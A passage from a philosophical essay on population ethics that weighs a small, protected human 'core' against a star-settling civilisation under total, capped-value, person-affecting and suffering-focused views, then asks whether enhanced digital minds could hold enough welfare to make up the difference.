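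This argument requires a curve that bends slowly at very large numbers. If the value of the universe is instead 1 − e^(−*T*/*K*), with *K* at 10¹⁰, the curve bends as sharply after 10³³ lives as at the beginning, and the core keeps its high score. But adding either future would do e^(10²³) times less good than it would in an empty universe, so almost any other moral reason would outweigh the survival of humanity.

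A defender of the core can avoid all this by placing the ceiling on the difference humanity makes and ignoring everyone else. Beckstead objects to ignoring people we can't affect. Suppose everyone we can affect is happy and a much larger number of people elsewhere are suffering. If we ignore the people elsewhere, we have to prefer this world to one in which the two groups' fortunes are reversed, even though far fewer people would suffer in the reversed world.

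Moorhouse and MacAskill object that a ceiling on the difference humanity makes violates stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. It is hard to see how a dominated option could be better. But suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, and humanity must choose between two plans without knowing which value is correct.

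| Value of the rest of the universe | Total if humanity is cautious | Total if humanity is bold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 (humanity adds 10) | 21 (humanity adds 21) |
| 10 | 20 (humanity adds 10) | 10 (humanity adds 0) |

The cautious plan gives an even chance of 10 or 20, and the bold plan gives an even chance of 10 or 21, so the bold plan dominates. Suppose we value a difference of *d* at 1 − e^(−*d*/10). The cautious plan makes a certain difference of 10, which is worth 0.63. The bold plan has an even chance of making a difference of 21 or 0, which is worth only 0.44, because a difference of 21 is worth less than twice as much as a difference of 10. On this view, we should choose the cautious plan even though it gives the universe worse prospects.

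This is a serious fault in a theory of which outcomes are better. It would be less serious in a theory of what people may reasonably care about, since someone might care specifically about what humanity achieves. Beckstead mentions falling back on a theory like the second, but that would no longer show that the core is nearly as good as the settled future.

### A small amount of misery

A defender who accepts these drawbacks still has to decide how to combine good lives with bad ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two methods. The first subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the ceiling to the balance. This favors imperfect futures, but it has a strange consequence. Suppose a million galaxies full of bad lives exactly cancel out a larger number of galaxies full of good ones. Adding a happy society around one star could then turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly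 great one.

The second method applies separate limits to the good and the bad, then subtracts the bad from the good. Suppose a happy society of 100 billion people around one star gets at least halfway to the upper limit, and an equally large amount of misery gets at least halfway to the lower one. Suppose also that a civilisation settles all 10²² reachable stars, and that one part in 10²² of what it creates is bad and the rest is good. The bad part is as large as a whole star system, so it takes away at least half of the achievable value. If there is no limit on how bad misery can be, an even smaller proportion would be enough to do this.

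The core has a great advantage here because it contains fewer people who could be miserable. Suppose that *K* is 10¹⁰ for both good and bad lives, and that a bad life is as bad as a good one is good. A future that has reached the upper limit scores 0.5 if it contains about 7 billion bad lives, which is about one life in 14,000 for the reference core and one in 10²⁰ for the settled future. Keeping bad lives that rare in the core would be very hard, but it is at least imaginable.

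If 1% of the core's members had bad lives, however, there would be 10¹² bad lives over a billion years. Total good and total bad would both reach their limits, so the core would score almost zero. If the same core had ended after about 470,000 years, it would have scored 0.94. Every later generation makes the future worse, although each has the same mixture of good and bad lives as earlier ones. Beard and Kaczmarek describe a similar result, in which adding more groups just like the existing ones turns a good population into a bad one, and find it as absurd as Parfit's Absurd Conclusion.

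A higher *K* makes the core less vulnerable to misery but makes it harder to get near the upper limit. If 100 billion people living around one star for a billion years got exactly halfway to that limit, *K* would be 1.4 × 10¹⁸, and the reference core would score only 0.00007 even if none of its members ever had a bad life. To score well, the core needs a *K* far below the number of its good lives and far above the number of its bad ones. If 1% of its lives are bad, it scores about 0.9 with *K* at 10¹³, but practically nothing at 10¹⁰ and less than 0.0001 at 10¹⁸.

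## Suffering-focused and person-affecting views

Even on views that cap the value happy lives can add, the first happy lives make the world better. On other views, failing to create a happy life is no loss, either because nobody exists to lose anything or because preventing suffering matters much more than adding happiness.

### Making people happy and making happy people

On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. Not conceiving a child is not worse for that child, who never exists. *Topics in Population Ethics* (Thomas 2016) quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that we favour "making people happy" but are "neutral about making happy people".

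Thomas imagines that the Earth will vaporise painlessly next year unless everyone now alive endures suffering slightly worse than a painless death. If they endure it, a thousand more generations will live good lives. The total view implies that they should endure it, but if we are neutral about creating happy people, they should let the Earth vaporise.

Most people who like the slogan make an exception for misery. They accept the procreation asymmetry, the view that we have a reason not to create someone who would be miserable but no reason to create someone who would be happy. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) motivates this view by noting that a miserable person has a complaint against whoever created them, while someone who would have been happy but was never created has no complaint.

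If everyone in the core lives well, nobody has a complaint about its size. It could stay at 10 million people, shrink to a hundred or die out because people stopped having children, and the settlers who were never created would be no worse off. But how it became small matters. If each generation were half the size of the one before, today's population would fall to 10 million in about ten generations, or roughly 300 years, without anyone dying early. A war that cut the population to 10 million in a week would be among the worst events possible.

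But any real future will contain some bad lives, so the asymmetry seems to support extinction. The few people with miserable lives would have a complaint about being created, while the happy majority would have had no complaint about being left out. In Thomas's example, Adam has a welfare of 10, and we could add Eve and Cain, who would have good lives, and Abel, whose welfare would be −1. Only Abel could complain, so it seems we should add nobody. Thomas resists this conclusion with the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that only justify it. The good lives of Eve and Cain don't require us to create them, but they may justify accepting Abel's slightly bad one. On asymmetric views of this kind, good lives can offset bad ones without making it a duty to create anybody.

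Mogensen reaches a similar result by comparing three outcomes:

| | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| Second outcome | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Third outcome | 5 | −1 | 5 |

The third outcome seems better than the second, because Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. If adding people with good lives is neutral, the first outcome is not better than the second. So the first is not better than the third either, even though the third contains a bad life. A core with a few unhappy members therefore need not be worse than extinction.

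But the same kind of reasoning weakens the case for survival. Suppose Afryea could live alone at welfare level 5, live at 6 alongside Beom-seok at 1, or live alongside Beom-seok with both at 5. The third outcome is better than the second because it has more welfare and shares it equally, but by neutrality it is not better than the first. So the second can't be better than the first either, even though Afryea gains and Beom-seok's life is worth living. Neutrality about the core's future members could likewise cancel out other reasons for keeping humanity going, such as its value as a thing worth preserving.

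### Better lives for whoever comes next

A view can be neutral about how many people exist and still take into account how well their lives go. Thomas describes a version of the asymmetry in which we compare two futures by adding up three things. The first is the effect on people who exist in both. The second is the difference in welfare between equal numbers of the people who exist in only one of them, treating each person in the larger group as having that group's average welfare. The third is the welfare of the surplus people in the larger future, who count only if their lives would be bad.

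At equal welfare, we then have no reason to prefer the future with 10³⁰ settlers. If the settlers average 60 and the core's members 100, the core is better by 40 units for each of 10¹⁴ people. If the settlers average 100.01, the settled future is better by 0.01 units for each of 10¹⁴ people, or 10¹² units in total, which outweighs a loss of 100 units for each of the 8 billion people now alive. A view that gives no weight to the number of happy people can therefore still require large sacrifices from the present generation for the sake of later generations' welfare. But if the alternative to the core is extinction, all of its future members are surplus, so as long as their lives are good, only the fate of people alive today matters.

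Thomas also describes "narrow" views, on which replacing future people with different, happier people is no improvement. Almost any large choice changes who is born later, so on these views it hardly matters whether the core's later members flourish or have lives just worth living. This is hard to accept, which is a good reason to prefer the "wide" version above.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan rejects neutrality altogether. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Roberts 2025) discusses his use of Jonathan Glover's case of a pill that gives everyone alive the best life they could have but leaves them all infertile. McMahan thinks it would be worse if everyone took the pill, and that the explanation must refer to the people who would then never live. He also argues that if a miserable child's interests count against creating it, a happy child's interests should count in favour.

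Roberts agrees that merely possible people matter, but holds that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. The miserable child's loss counts because the child exists in the outcome that is bad for it, while the happy child's loss of the chance to live does not count because the child never exists in the outcome where that loss occurs. On this view, adding happy people is neutral as long as no available outcome would be better still for them. This answers the parity argument, but it comes close to restating the asymmetry as a rule about losses, and anyone who thinks taking the pill would be a catastrophe has little reason to accept that rule.

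### A universe for the people already here

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argues that whether distant galaxies matter to someone who cares only about existing people depends on how long those people could live. If none of them will survive to use the stars, each would lose about 40 years of life in a sudden extinction, a disaster on the same scale as poverty or disease. But advances in medicine or computing might let some of them live for billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%. A 1% chance of a billion good years is worth 10 million years in expectation, or 250,000 times the 40 years.

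This assumes that extra years and resources keep improving a life. Bostrom notes that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money, but thinks that future technology may offer better ways to turn resources into welfare. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster could run 10³⁸ human minds at once, so each of today's 8 billion people could have the computing power of about 10²⁸ minds.

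The best future on this view might have unconscious machines settling the stars for a group of people who never need to have children. The group's ideal size would be the number of people alive when that future began. Losing any of them would be bad, but they would not need to be replaced.

Speed also matters much more on person-affecting views than on the total view. On the total view, Bostrom found that cutting existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of over 10 million years. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If delay means they miss the benefits, a one-point cut in risk is worth a delay of only about 16 months on a person-affecting view.

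Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this person-affecting approach to developing AI far more capable than humans. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For example, suppose people have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if all went well. A 3% chance of success then gives an expected 42 years, so a 97% chance that everyone dies would be acceptable.

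The same sum justifies killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. It would even justify killing everyone except a core of 10 million, if each survivor gained more than 32,000 years. A person-affecting theory can add a rule against killing, but that rule does not follow from adding up the benefits to existing people. In the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reply apparently written by Bostrom presents the person-affecting stance as one possible part of a more plausible view, not as one he would endorse on its own.

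### Giving suffering extra weight

Suffering-focused views are based on the badness of suffering, no matter who experiences it or when. The mildest kind still adds up happiness and suffering but gives suffering more weight. Suppose that each life in both futures contains 100 units of happiness and 2 of suffering, and that a unit of suffering counts *k* times as much as a unit of happiness. Each life is then worth 100 − 2*k*.

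| Weight on suffering (*k*) | Value of each life | Reference core | Settled future | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 9.8 × 10¹⁵ | 9.8 × 10³¹ | Settled future, core, empty world |
| 25 | 50 | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10³¹ | Settled future, core, empty world |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All equal |
| 60 | −20 | −2 × 10¹⁵ | −2 × 10³¹ | Empty world, core, settled future |

Below a weight of 50, the core has 10⁻¹⁶ of the settled future's value, as on the total view. Above 50, the core is far less bad than the settled future, but an empty world is better than either, so the core is not the best outcome at any weight. The scale of achievable value no longer works above 50, because extinction is both its zero and the best feasible outcome.

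The core can rank first if its members suffer less than the settlers do. With *k* at 60 and 1 unit of suffering per life in the core, the core is worth 4 × 10¹⁵, while the settled future is still worth −2 × 10³¹. A small community might find it easier to prevent abuse and treat pain, which could be a good reason to stay small. But a larger civilisation that kept suffering just as low would be better by the same reasoning.

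We do not know how much happiness or suffering future lives will contain. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) finds that if we are ignorant enough about whether the long-term future would be good on balance, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than some global health charities. Giving suffering extra weight makes it even harder to predict whether the total value would be positive or negative.

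Giving suffering extra weight also doesn't rule out some trade-offs that trouble people with suffering-focused views. Suppose every member of the core has a life with 1,000 units of suffering and no happiness. If *k* is 50, their suffering counts for −5 × 10¹⁸, so slightly more than 5 × 10¹⁸ other lives with one unit of happiness each would make the whole population good. Arrhenius has called a result of this kind the Very Repugnant Conclusion. A higher weight would not satisfy people who think no number of mild pleasures can make up for torture.

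### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

On a threshold view, some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness elsewhere can make up for it. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, considers a version about whole lives: there is some level of misery at which adding a single life makes the world worse, however many excellent lives come with it. He derives this from premises that many people find plausible:

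1. Some number of tortured lives would be worse than any number of lives that are only slightly bad.
2. If so, a single tortured life is also worse than any number of slightly bad ones. If one tortured life were no worse than, say, a million slightly bad lives, then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion million slightly bad ones, which conflicts with the first step when the number in that step is ten billion.
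3. Any group of good lives can be outweighed by enough slightly bad lives.
4. One tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives, so it outweighs the good ones too.

The argument assumes that we can always compare two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking. Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion and examines several ways to avoid it.

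If some populations are incomparable, the second step fails, but it still follows that some number of tortured lives outweighs any number of good ones. The philosopher Tim Mulgan used ten billion in the case behind the first premise. With that number as the limit, the core stays below it if fewer than one life in 10,000 is tortured, while the settled future stays below it only if fewer than one in 10²⁰ is. On this weaker view, a good core can be better than an empty world. The view also favours small populations more than the original does, but only because the limit stays at ten billion however many people exist.

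We could reject the first premise and accept that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony. Or we could reject the third and hold that some lives are so good in deep respects, such as autonomy or meaning, that no number of slightly bad lives can outweigh them. Then even a small core of such lives could make up for any number of wild animals whose lives were slightly bad. But those lives could also make up for torture, unless we treated torture as a still deeper kind of evil.

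Defenders of threshold views also have to say where the threshold lies. If a slightly weaker pain is always almost as bad as a stronger one, it seems odd that happiness could outweigh the weaker pain but not the stronger. Vinding (2020), in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, replies that these views need no abrupt break, and that critics make them look worse by defining the threshold by an external stimulus, such as the temperature of a hot object. Vinding prefers to define it by how bad the experience is. This describes what matters better, but it remains hard to say why no amount of happiness could make up for experiences past a certain point.

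Some people find support for the view in Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a whole city's happiness depends on keeping one child in misery. Mogensen thinks readers object to using the child as a means to the city's happiness. He imagines a different case, in which the child lives in a distant country and suffers for unrelated reasons, but helping it would destroy the happy city. In this case, he no longer feels that the city's happiness is too little to justify leaving the child in misery. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld reports the opposite reaction to a similar case, so the example is inconclusive.

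### The chance of one unbearable life

If even one unbearable life is too many, a larger population is riskier because it is more likely to contain one. Suppose each life has the same independent chance *p* of being unbearable. The chance that at least one of *N* lives is unbearable is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which is very close to 1 − e^(−*Np*) when *p* is small.

| Chance per life | Expected number in the core | Chance of at least one in the core | Expected number in the settled future | Chance of at least one in the settled future |
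|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹¹ | 1,000 | almost 1 | 10¹⁹ | almost 1 |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 | 63% | 10¹⁶ | almost 1 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.1 | about 10% | 10¹⁵ | almost 1 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.001 | 0.1% | 10¹³ | almost 1 |
| 10⁻³¹ | 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.1 | about 10% |

To have a 90% chance of avoiding every unbearable life, the core would need to keep the chance of one to 10⁻¹⁵ per life. If only one of the 117 billion humans who have ever lived had had an unbearable life, the rate would be about 8.5 × 10⁻¹², and at that rate the core would contain about 850 such lives. The core would therefore have to be thousands of times safer than the past even on this very generous assumption. The true historical rate is surely far higher, unless the threshold for an unbearable life is extreme.

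The risks may not be independent, since a tyrant or a fault shared by every brain emulation could make a whole population miserable at once. If the main danger is a single event with a 1% chance in either future, both futures have about the same chance of containing at least one unbearable life. The settled future would still contain far more such lives if the event happened.

Anyone who gives absolute priority to avoiding such lives must prefer an empty world even to a core with a one in a billion chance of containing one. Mogensen suggests that the threshold could be so low that we are unsure whether anyone would ever fall below it, but this avoids the problem only if some chances are small enough to ignore. If we ignore chances below 1%, and each life has a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of falling below the threshold, the population could include up to about 10¹³ lives, or a million people at a time for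 a billion years. Adding happy lives would be better up to that limit, but an empty world would be better than any larger population. Of all the suffering-focused views, this one most clearly supports a small core as the ideal.

The result depends on how we divide up our choices. Settling one star with ten billion people for a century adds only a one in 100,000 chance of an unbearable life, so we could ignore the risk. But if we made the same choice for every star and every century, we would settle them all and end up with about 10¹⁵ unbearable lives.

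### The empty world

Strict negative utilitarianism counts only suffering. If each life contains 2 units of suffering, the core is worth −2 × 10¹⁴, the settled future is worth −2 × 10³⁰, and an empty world is worth zero. A smaller core is therefore always better, and having none is best.

Its defenders start from how bad life already is for many of those who live it. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, writes that "overall, sentient beings on Earth fare terribly badly", and points to the worst cruelty that humans suffer, the conditions of farmed chickens and fish, and the many wild animals that die soon after birth. These harms are a serious reason to doubt that the world is good on balance. They are much weaker evidence about a core that machines could protect from violence, hunger and disease, so the case against such a core has to rest mainly on giving suffering priority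 over happiness.

The usual objection to negative utilitarianism is that it implies the painless end of all life would be good. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised this objection against his own similar view in 1955, and R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958. Parfit thinks that, as with the Repugnant Conclusion, the view can't be defended by saying that nobody can bring the outcome about, so anyone who is sure the outcome would be very bad should reject the view.

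Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism has equally disturbing implications. If someone could painlessly kill everyone in a paradise free of suffering and replace them with beings who had slightly more total welfare, a traditional utilitarian would have to approve. By the same reasoning, it would be right to kill the core's 10 million members if that were the only way to make room for the settled future.

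A commenter in the forum thread *How do most utilitarians feel about replacement thought* answers that it would be absurd not to leave existing beings at least one galaxy out of billions. Leaving them one in 20 billion would use a twenty-billionth of the available resources. This is a good reason to doubt that utilitarians would kill anyone in practice, but it does not change what their theory implies when no such compromise is possible.

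Knutsson's comparison shows that traditional utilitarians can't dismiss negative utilitarianism merely because it could recommend killing. Mogensen points out that a ranking of outcomes does not tell us what we may do, so someone could think an empty world best and still hold that killing people to get there is wrong. But Parfit's objection is about which outcome is best, and neither argument answers it. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, revises the theory to count frustrated needs instead of pain, so that it no longer requires us to end all sentient life.

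Mogensen says that few contemporary philosophers take negative utilitarianism seriously. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I’m Not a Negative Utilitarian* disputes such claims, citing J. W. N. Watkins, who called himself "sort of negative utilitarian", and Arrhenius and Bykvist, who placed themselves in "the negative utilitarian family". But Knutsson lists Arrhenius and Bykvist among those who have endorsed the world destruction argument, so they do not seem to sympathize with the strict form of the view.

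Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On "equivalence views", one of which Torres holds, only the process can be bad, because of the suffering and early deaths it causes. On "further-loss views", the absence of future people or of things such as art and science is also bad. On "pro-extinctionist" views, being extinct is better than continuing to exist, though nearly everyone who holds such a view thinks a violent extinction would be terrible. Torres quotes Knutsson, who says that "an empty world is the best possible world" but denies that it would be good.

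By that standard, a core is a needless risk if humanity could end peacefully, but much better than a settled universe. It might also be an acceptable compromise with people who want to live and have children. David Benatar, who thinks coming into existence is always a harm, allows for something similar. He accepts extinction only if it results from people choosing not to have children, but worries that the last generation would have miserable lives with nobody younger to support them. In what he calls "phased extinction", people might be justified in having a few more children so that the population could decline gradually. If machines could care for the last generation, there would be less reason to have those children.

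Mogensen argues that Benatar's case for extinction fails. Benatar thinks that a life of constant mild pleasure with no pain would be neither better nor worse than never existing. But a life with one wonderful period and one slightly painful period seems better than the mildly pleasant life, so it can't be worse than never existing. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would apparently have to deny that great happiness can ever make up for a little pain, even within one person's life.

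Human extinction would not satisfy a strict negative utilitarian, because other animals would go on suffering. Some people might want humanity to survive so that it could help those animals. But if unconscious machines could help them instead, the conscious core would be unnecessary. For a strict negative utilitarian, the uninhabited society that Bostrom described as a catastrophe would then be the best feasible future, as long as the machines prevented any new suffering.

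## How much welfare a few enhanced minds could hold

In most of the comparisons so far, each member of the core has about as much welfare as an ordinary happy person. Enhanced minds, altered or built to have far more welfare than any ordinary human, might make up for the core's small numbers.

### The size of the gap

For the core to match the settled future, each member needs 10¹⁶ times as much welfare per moment as a settler, because the settled future has 10¹⁶ times as many people at any moment. If the settlers live on computers, 10³⁸ of them are alive at any time, and the factor rises to 10³¹. A critical level hardly changes this. If the level is 10 and each biological settler has a lifetime welfare of 100, each core life needs a welfare of about 9 × 10¹⁷, compared with 10¹⁸ on the total view.

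Longer lives would add little. A population of ten million sustained for a billion years has 10¹⁶ years of life in total, whether it consists of 10¹⁴ people who each live for a century or 10⁷ people who live the whole time. Each long life contains ten million times as much welfare, which is offset by there being ten million times fewer lives. With a critical level of 10 per life, the longer lives raise the core's value by only about 11%. The extra welfare has to come from fitting more welfare into each calendar year.

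In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries", beings that get more welfare than humans from the same resources. Two of these, fast copying and a low cost of living, mostly allow more minds to exist. A critic notes in the forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* that outnumbering humans doesn't show that any one digital mind would be better at turning resources into welfare. The other seven concern what happens inside a single mind, so those are the ones that could help a small conscious population hold more welfare.

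### Running faster

Computer chips perform billions of steps per second, while neurons fire at most about a hundred times per second. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think digital minds with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than ours, and perhaps millions. A mind running a million times faster would experience a century in about 53 minutes. If welfare depends on experienced time, each calendar year would contain a million times as much welfare. The core would still need 10¹⁰ times as much welfare to match the biological settlers, or 10²⁵ times as much to match those on computers.

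Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate by Robin Hanson that doubling a mind's speed takes close to twice the hardware, up to speeds far beyond human speed, after which the hardware needed rises more steeply. At that rate, 10 million minds running a million times faster would need about as much hardware as 10¹³ emulations running at normal speed. Both groups would have the same total amount of experience, so on the total view speeding up a few minds is about as good as running many slower ones.

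A core of few minds can therefore still need a lot of resources. If the hardware needed stayed proportional to welfare, however much the core held, matching the biological settlers would take the hardware of 10²³ ordinary emulations. On Bostrom's figures in *Astronomical Waste*, a single star could power that with 1% of its output. But matching 10³⁸ settlers running on computers would take every star in the supercluster, just as running the settlers themselves would.

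The cost can't stay proportional indefinitely, because signals can't travel faster than light. Light travels just over an inch during each step of a 10-gigahertz computer. Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018) points out that fast thinkers therefore have to be small. We can estimate how small from signal delays in the human brain, which the online essay *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* puts at between a few and about 100 milliseconds. Suppose a signal has to cross an enhanced mind in what feels to that mind like 100 milliseconds.

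| Speed compared with a human | Greatest possible width of the mind |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 km |
| 10⁶ | 30 m |
| 10¹⁰ | 3 mm |
| 10¹⁶ | 3 nanometres |

Three nanometres is about the width of a dozen atoms, far too small for a mind, so speed alone can't close even the smaller gap. However, this limit does seem to allow a millionfold speed-up.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone who already exists could be sped up, so speeding up minds matters even on person-affecting views. But only minds on computers can be sped up this way. If silicon can't support consciousness, the core has to live at roughly human speed and still needs the full factor of 10¹⁶ to match biological settlers.

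### More pleasure in each moment

Human pleasures evolved because they led our ancestors to do things that helped them reproduce, and most soon fade. We enjoy food less once we are full, boredom and tolerance dull repeated pleasures, and not everyone can enjoy higher status than others. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers could loosen these limits in a digital mind, so that it spent most of its time near the top of the human range of pleasure and little or none in pain. They call this "hedonic skew".

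However, this route can't take a mind beyond the best that humans already feel. If our best moments are 100 times as good as an ordinary pleasant one, a mind that had only such moments would gain a factor of 100. Some people have described much better moments. In the Forethought essay *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy, as saying that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he sometimes felt. If "a few" means five, those seconds were about 60 million times as good as ordinary ones. They think he was probably exaggerating, but even if he wasn't, a core that felt this bliss at every moment would still fall short.

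| What each member of the core has | Factor still needed to match biological settlers | Factor still needed to match settlers on computers |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary good life | 10¹⁶ | 10³¹ |
| A millionfold speed-up | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁵ |
| The same speed, with every moment 100 times as good | 10⁸ | 10²³ |
| The same speed, with Dostoevsky's bliss at every moment | about 160 | about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |

The forum critic doubts that a mind that never tired of its pleasures could function, since it might repeat one of them forever. This matters less in a core, where machines could look after the mind. A harder worry to answer is that the best lives may contain a balance of different goods. Boredom would then be useful because it makes us move from one good to another, and a mind without it might have a great deal of pleasure but few other goods.

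Biological members of the core would gain less from hedonic skew. Shulman and Bostrom expect changing an existing brain to be harder than designing a new mind. They also warn that radical changes could destroy someone's personal identity, in which case the changes would replace members of the core rather than make them happier.

A more speculative route is to create pleasures beyond anything a human brain can feel, which Shulman and Bostrom call extending the "hedonic range". They support this with an evolutionary argument. An animal can lose all its chances to reproduce by staying in a fire for a few moments, but no single meal or act of sex offers nearly as large a gain per second. Selection for extreme pain was therefore stronger than selection for extreme pleasure. If that left human pleasures weaker than human pains, engineers might be able to make pleasures as good as the worst pains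 are bad. The argument makes it plausible that other minds could exceed the human limit on pleasure. But it suggests a new limit no higher than the intensity of the worst human pain, which is probably nowhere near 10¹⁰ times that of the greatest human pleasure.

The same techniques could produce extreme suffering. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) discusses hardware designed to produce as much pleasure or pain as possible per unit of energy. Knutsson replies that even if both kinds were equally efficient once built, the hardware for pain might be cheaper or easier to make. In a core of enhanced minds, a fault in one mind could cause more suffering than a whole planet of ordinary people could experience.

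### Whether one mind's pleasure can be more intense than another's

All of this assumes that we can compare the intensity of pleasures across minds. The forum critic thinks that one of the best accounts of such comparisons implies that every mind capable of pleasure has the same maximum intensity. If so, extending the range would add nothing, and the core would have to rely on speed, hedonic skew and perhaps size.

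A commenter on the post replies that we can at least compare two identical brains. If we changed one slightly, for instance by removing some of the neurons that cause pain, and then gave both the same injury, the altered brain would presumably feel less pain. Someone could copy a human brain onto a computer and make a long series of changes like this, each of which clearly increased its pleasure. This seems to me a good reason to think that the maximum can vary. But the commenter doubts that there is always a fact about how much more intense one experience is than another, and the claim that an enhanced mind has 10¹⁰ times as much welfare can be true only if there is such a fact.

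The intensity of pleasure might also have a natural maximum. A pleasure that takes up all of a mind's attention and overrides everything else it cares about seems as intense as a pleasure could be. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a larger mind might be "more conscious" and so contain more of this maximal pleasure. The mind's size would then be what matters, not the intensity of what it feels.

Physics probably sets some limit too. Manheim argues in *What is the upper limit of value?* that because matter can store and process only so much information, there is a very large but finite limit on how much value our decisions can create. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) asks whether there is a limit to how much value one kilogram of matter could embody, but does not answer it. So physics doesn't rule out a factor of 10¹⁶, but it gives no reason to expect one.

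### Stronger preferences and greater achievements

Pleasure may not be all there is to welfare. Some philosophers think a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital mind could have wants that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist. But a mind can't be more than fully satisfied, so on this view it would need more wants that count toward its welfare, or stronger ones, to have more welfare than a satisfied human.

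It is unclear what it would mean for a mind to want something with superhuman strength. Decision theorists represent an agent's preferences with numbers, called utilities, that describe its choices between gambles. Multiplying all these numbers by a million leaves the choices unchanged, so the choices show how much the agent wants one thing compared with another, but not how its wants compare in strength with another agent's. We could scale the utilities so that every agent's preferences counted equally, but then no mind's preferences could count for more than a human's. Shulman and Bostrom object that this would give a digital thermostat as much weight as a person, and would ignore the emotions we normally use to judge how much someone cares. These are good objections to equal weighting, but they don't show that a mind could have preferences a million times stronger than ours.

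Other philosophers think some things are good for us whether or not we want or enjoy them, such as knowledge, achievement, friendship, virtue and the appreciation of beauty. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could have many of these goods in extreme forms. On one account, for example, the best achievements are difficult goals that someone reaches by dividing a plan into ever more detailed parts. A digital mind that never lost interest or concentration could carry out far more elaborate plans than any human. It might also have more and deeper friendships and keep them for much longer.

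Some of these goods have obvious limits. A mind can't do better than never acting wrongly. Friendship requires other conscious beings, so nobody in a core of 10 million can have more than 10 million friends, 100,000 times as many as someone with a hundred. Knowledge and achievement are more open-ended, but nobody has a scale for judging whether one mind's knowledge is worth 10¹⁰ times another's. The critic adds that a mind built to have as much as possible of one good might have very little of the others. On this view of welfare, enhanced minds could plausibly live much better than we do, but I see no way to measure how much better.

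### What surveys and animal research show

The pilot survey in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023) provides some evidence of how widely the intensity of human experience varies. In it, 97 adults recalled their most pleasurable and most painful experiences and estimated how many times more intense the most extreme one was than the second most extreme. Over half said it was at least twice as intense. If similar steps continue down to the mildest feelings, human pleasures and pains vary in intensity by at least a factor of 100, which takes fewer than seven doublings.

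This extrapolates from the top two experiences in each person's memory, and the survey gives no direct evidence about the steps further down. People may also exaggerate, or find it hard to put feelings into numbers. But other evidence also suggests a wide range. Users of one scale for the pain of cluster headaches treat a 10 as ten times as intense as a 5, not twice. The entomologist Justin Schmidt, who let insects sting him so he could rate the pain, said that ten honeybee stings equal one from a harvester ant, and ten of those equal one from a bullet ant. A range of 100 or more within a human life therefore seems likely, though that is far below 10¹⁰.

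The survey also lists reasons for doubt, a few of which apply differently to engineered minds. A neuron has to recover briefly after each signal, which limits how much activity a brain can sustain, but a computer need not have the same limit. Intense feelings may use a lot of energy, so natural selection may have favored feelings no stronger than necessary. Engineers might accept that energy use, but they would still have to supply the energy.

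Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has compared different kinds of animal mind by estimating the welfare ranges of 11 farmed species. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states an animal can be in at a given time. There is no agreed measure of how intense a feeling is, so the researchers checked for over 100 traits that might indicate it, such as the ability to stop a learned response that no longer brings a reward. They combined the results in several models and adjusted them for the probability that each species can feel anything at all.

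If the human welfare range is 1, their median estimates are 0.52 for pigs, 0.33 for chickens, 0.07 for bees and 0.002 for silkworms. Without that adjustment, they think there is a 65% chance that the welfare ranges of humans and the vertebrates they studied are within a factor of ten of one another. These estimates assume that only pleasure and pain matter, but Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that other theories of welfare would probably change the differences between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten.

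The researchers call their estimates placeholders. They usually recorded a trait as present or absent, although many traits come in degrees, and this could make species look more alike than they are. The animals' nervous systems also all evolved under similar pressures. A narrow range among these animals is therefore weak evidence about minds that engineers might design to have as much welfare as possible.

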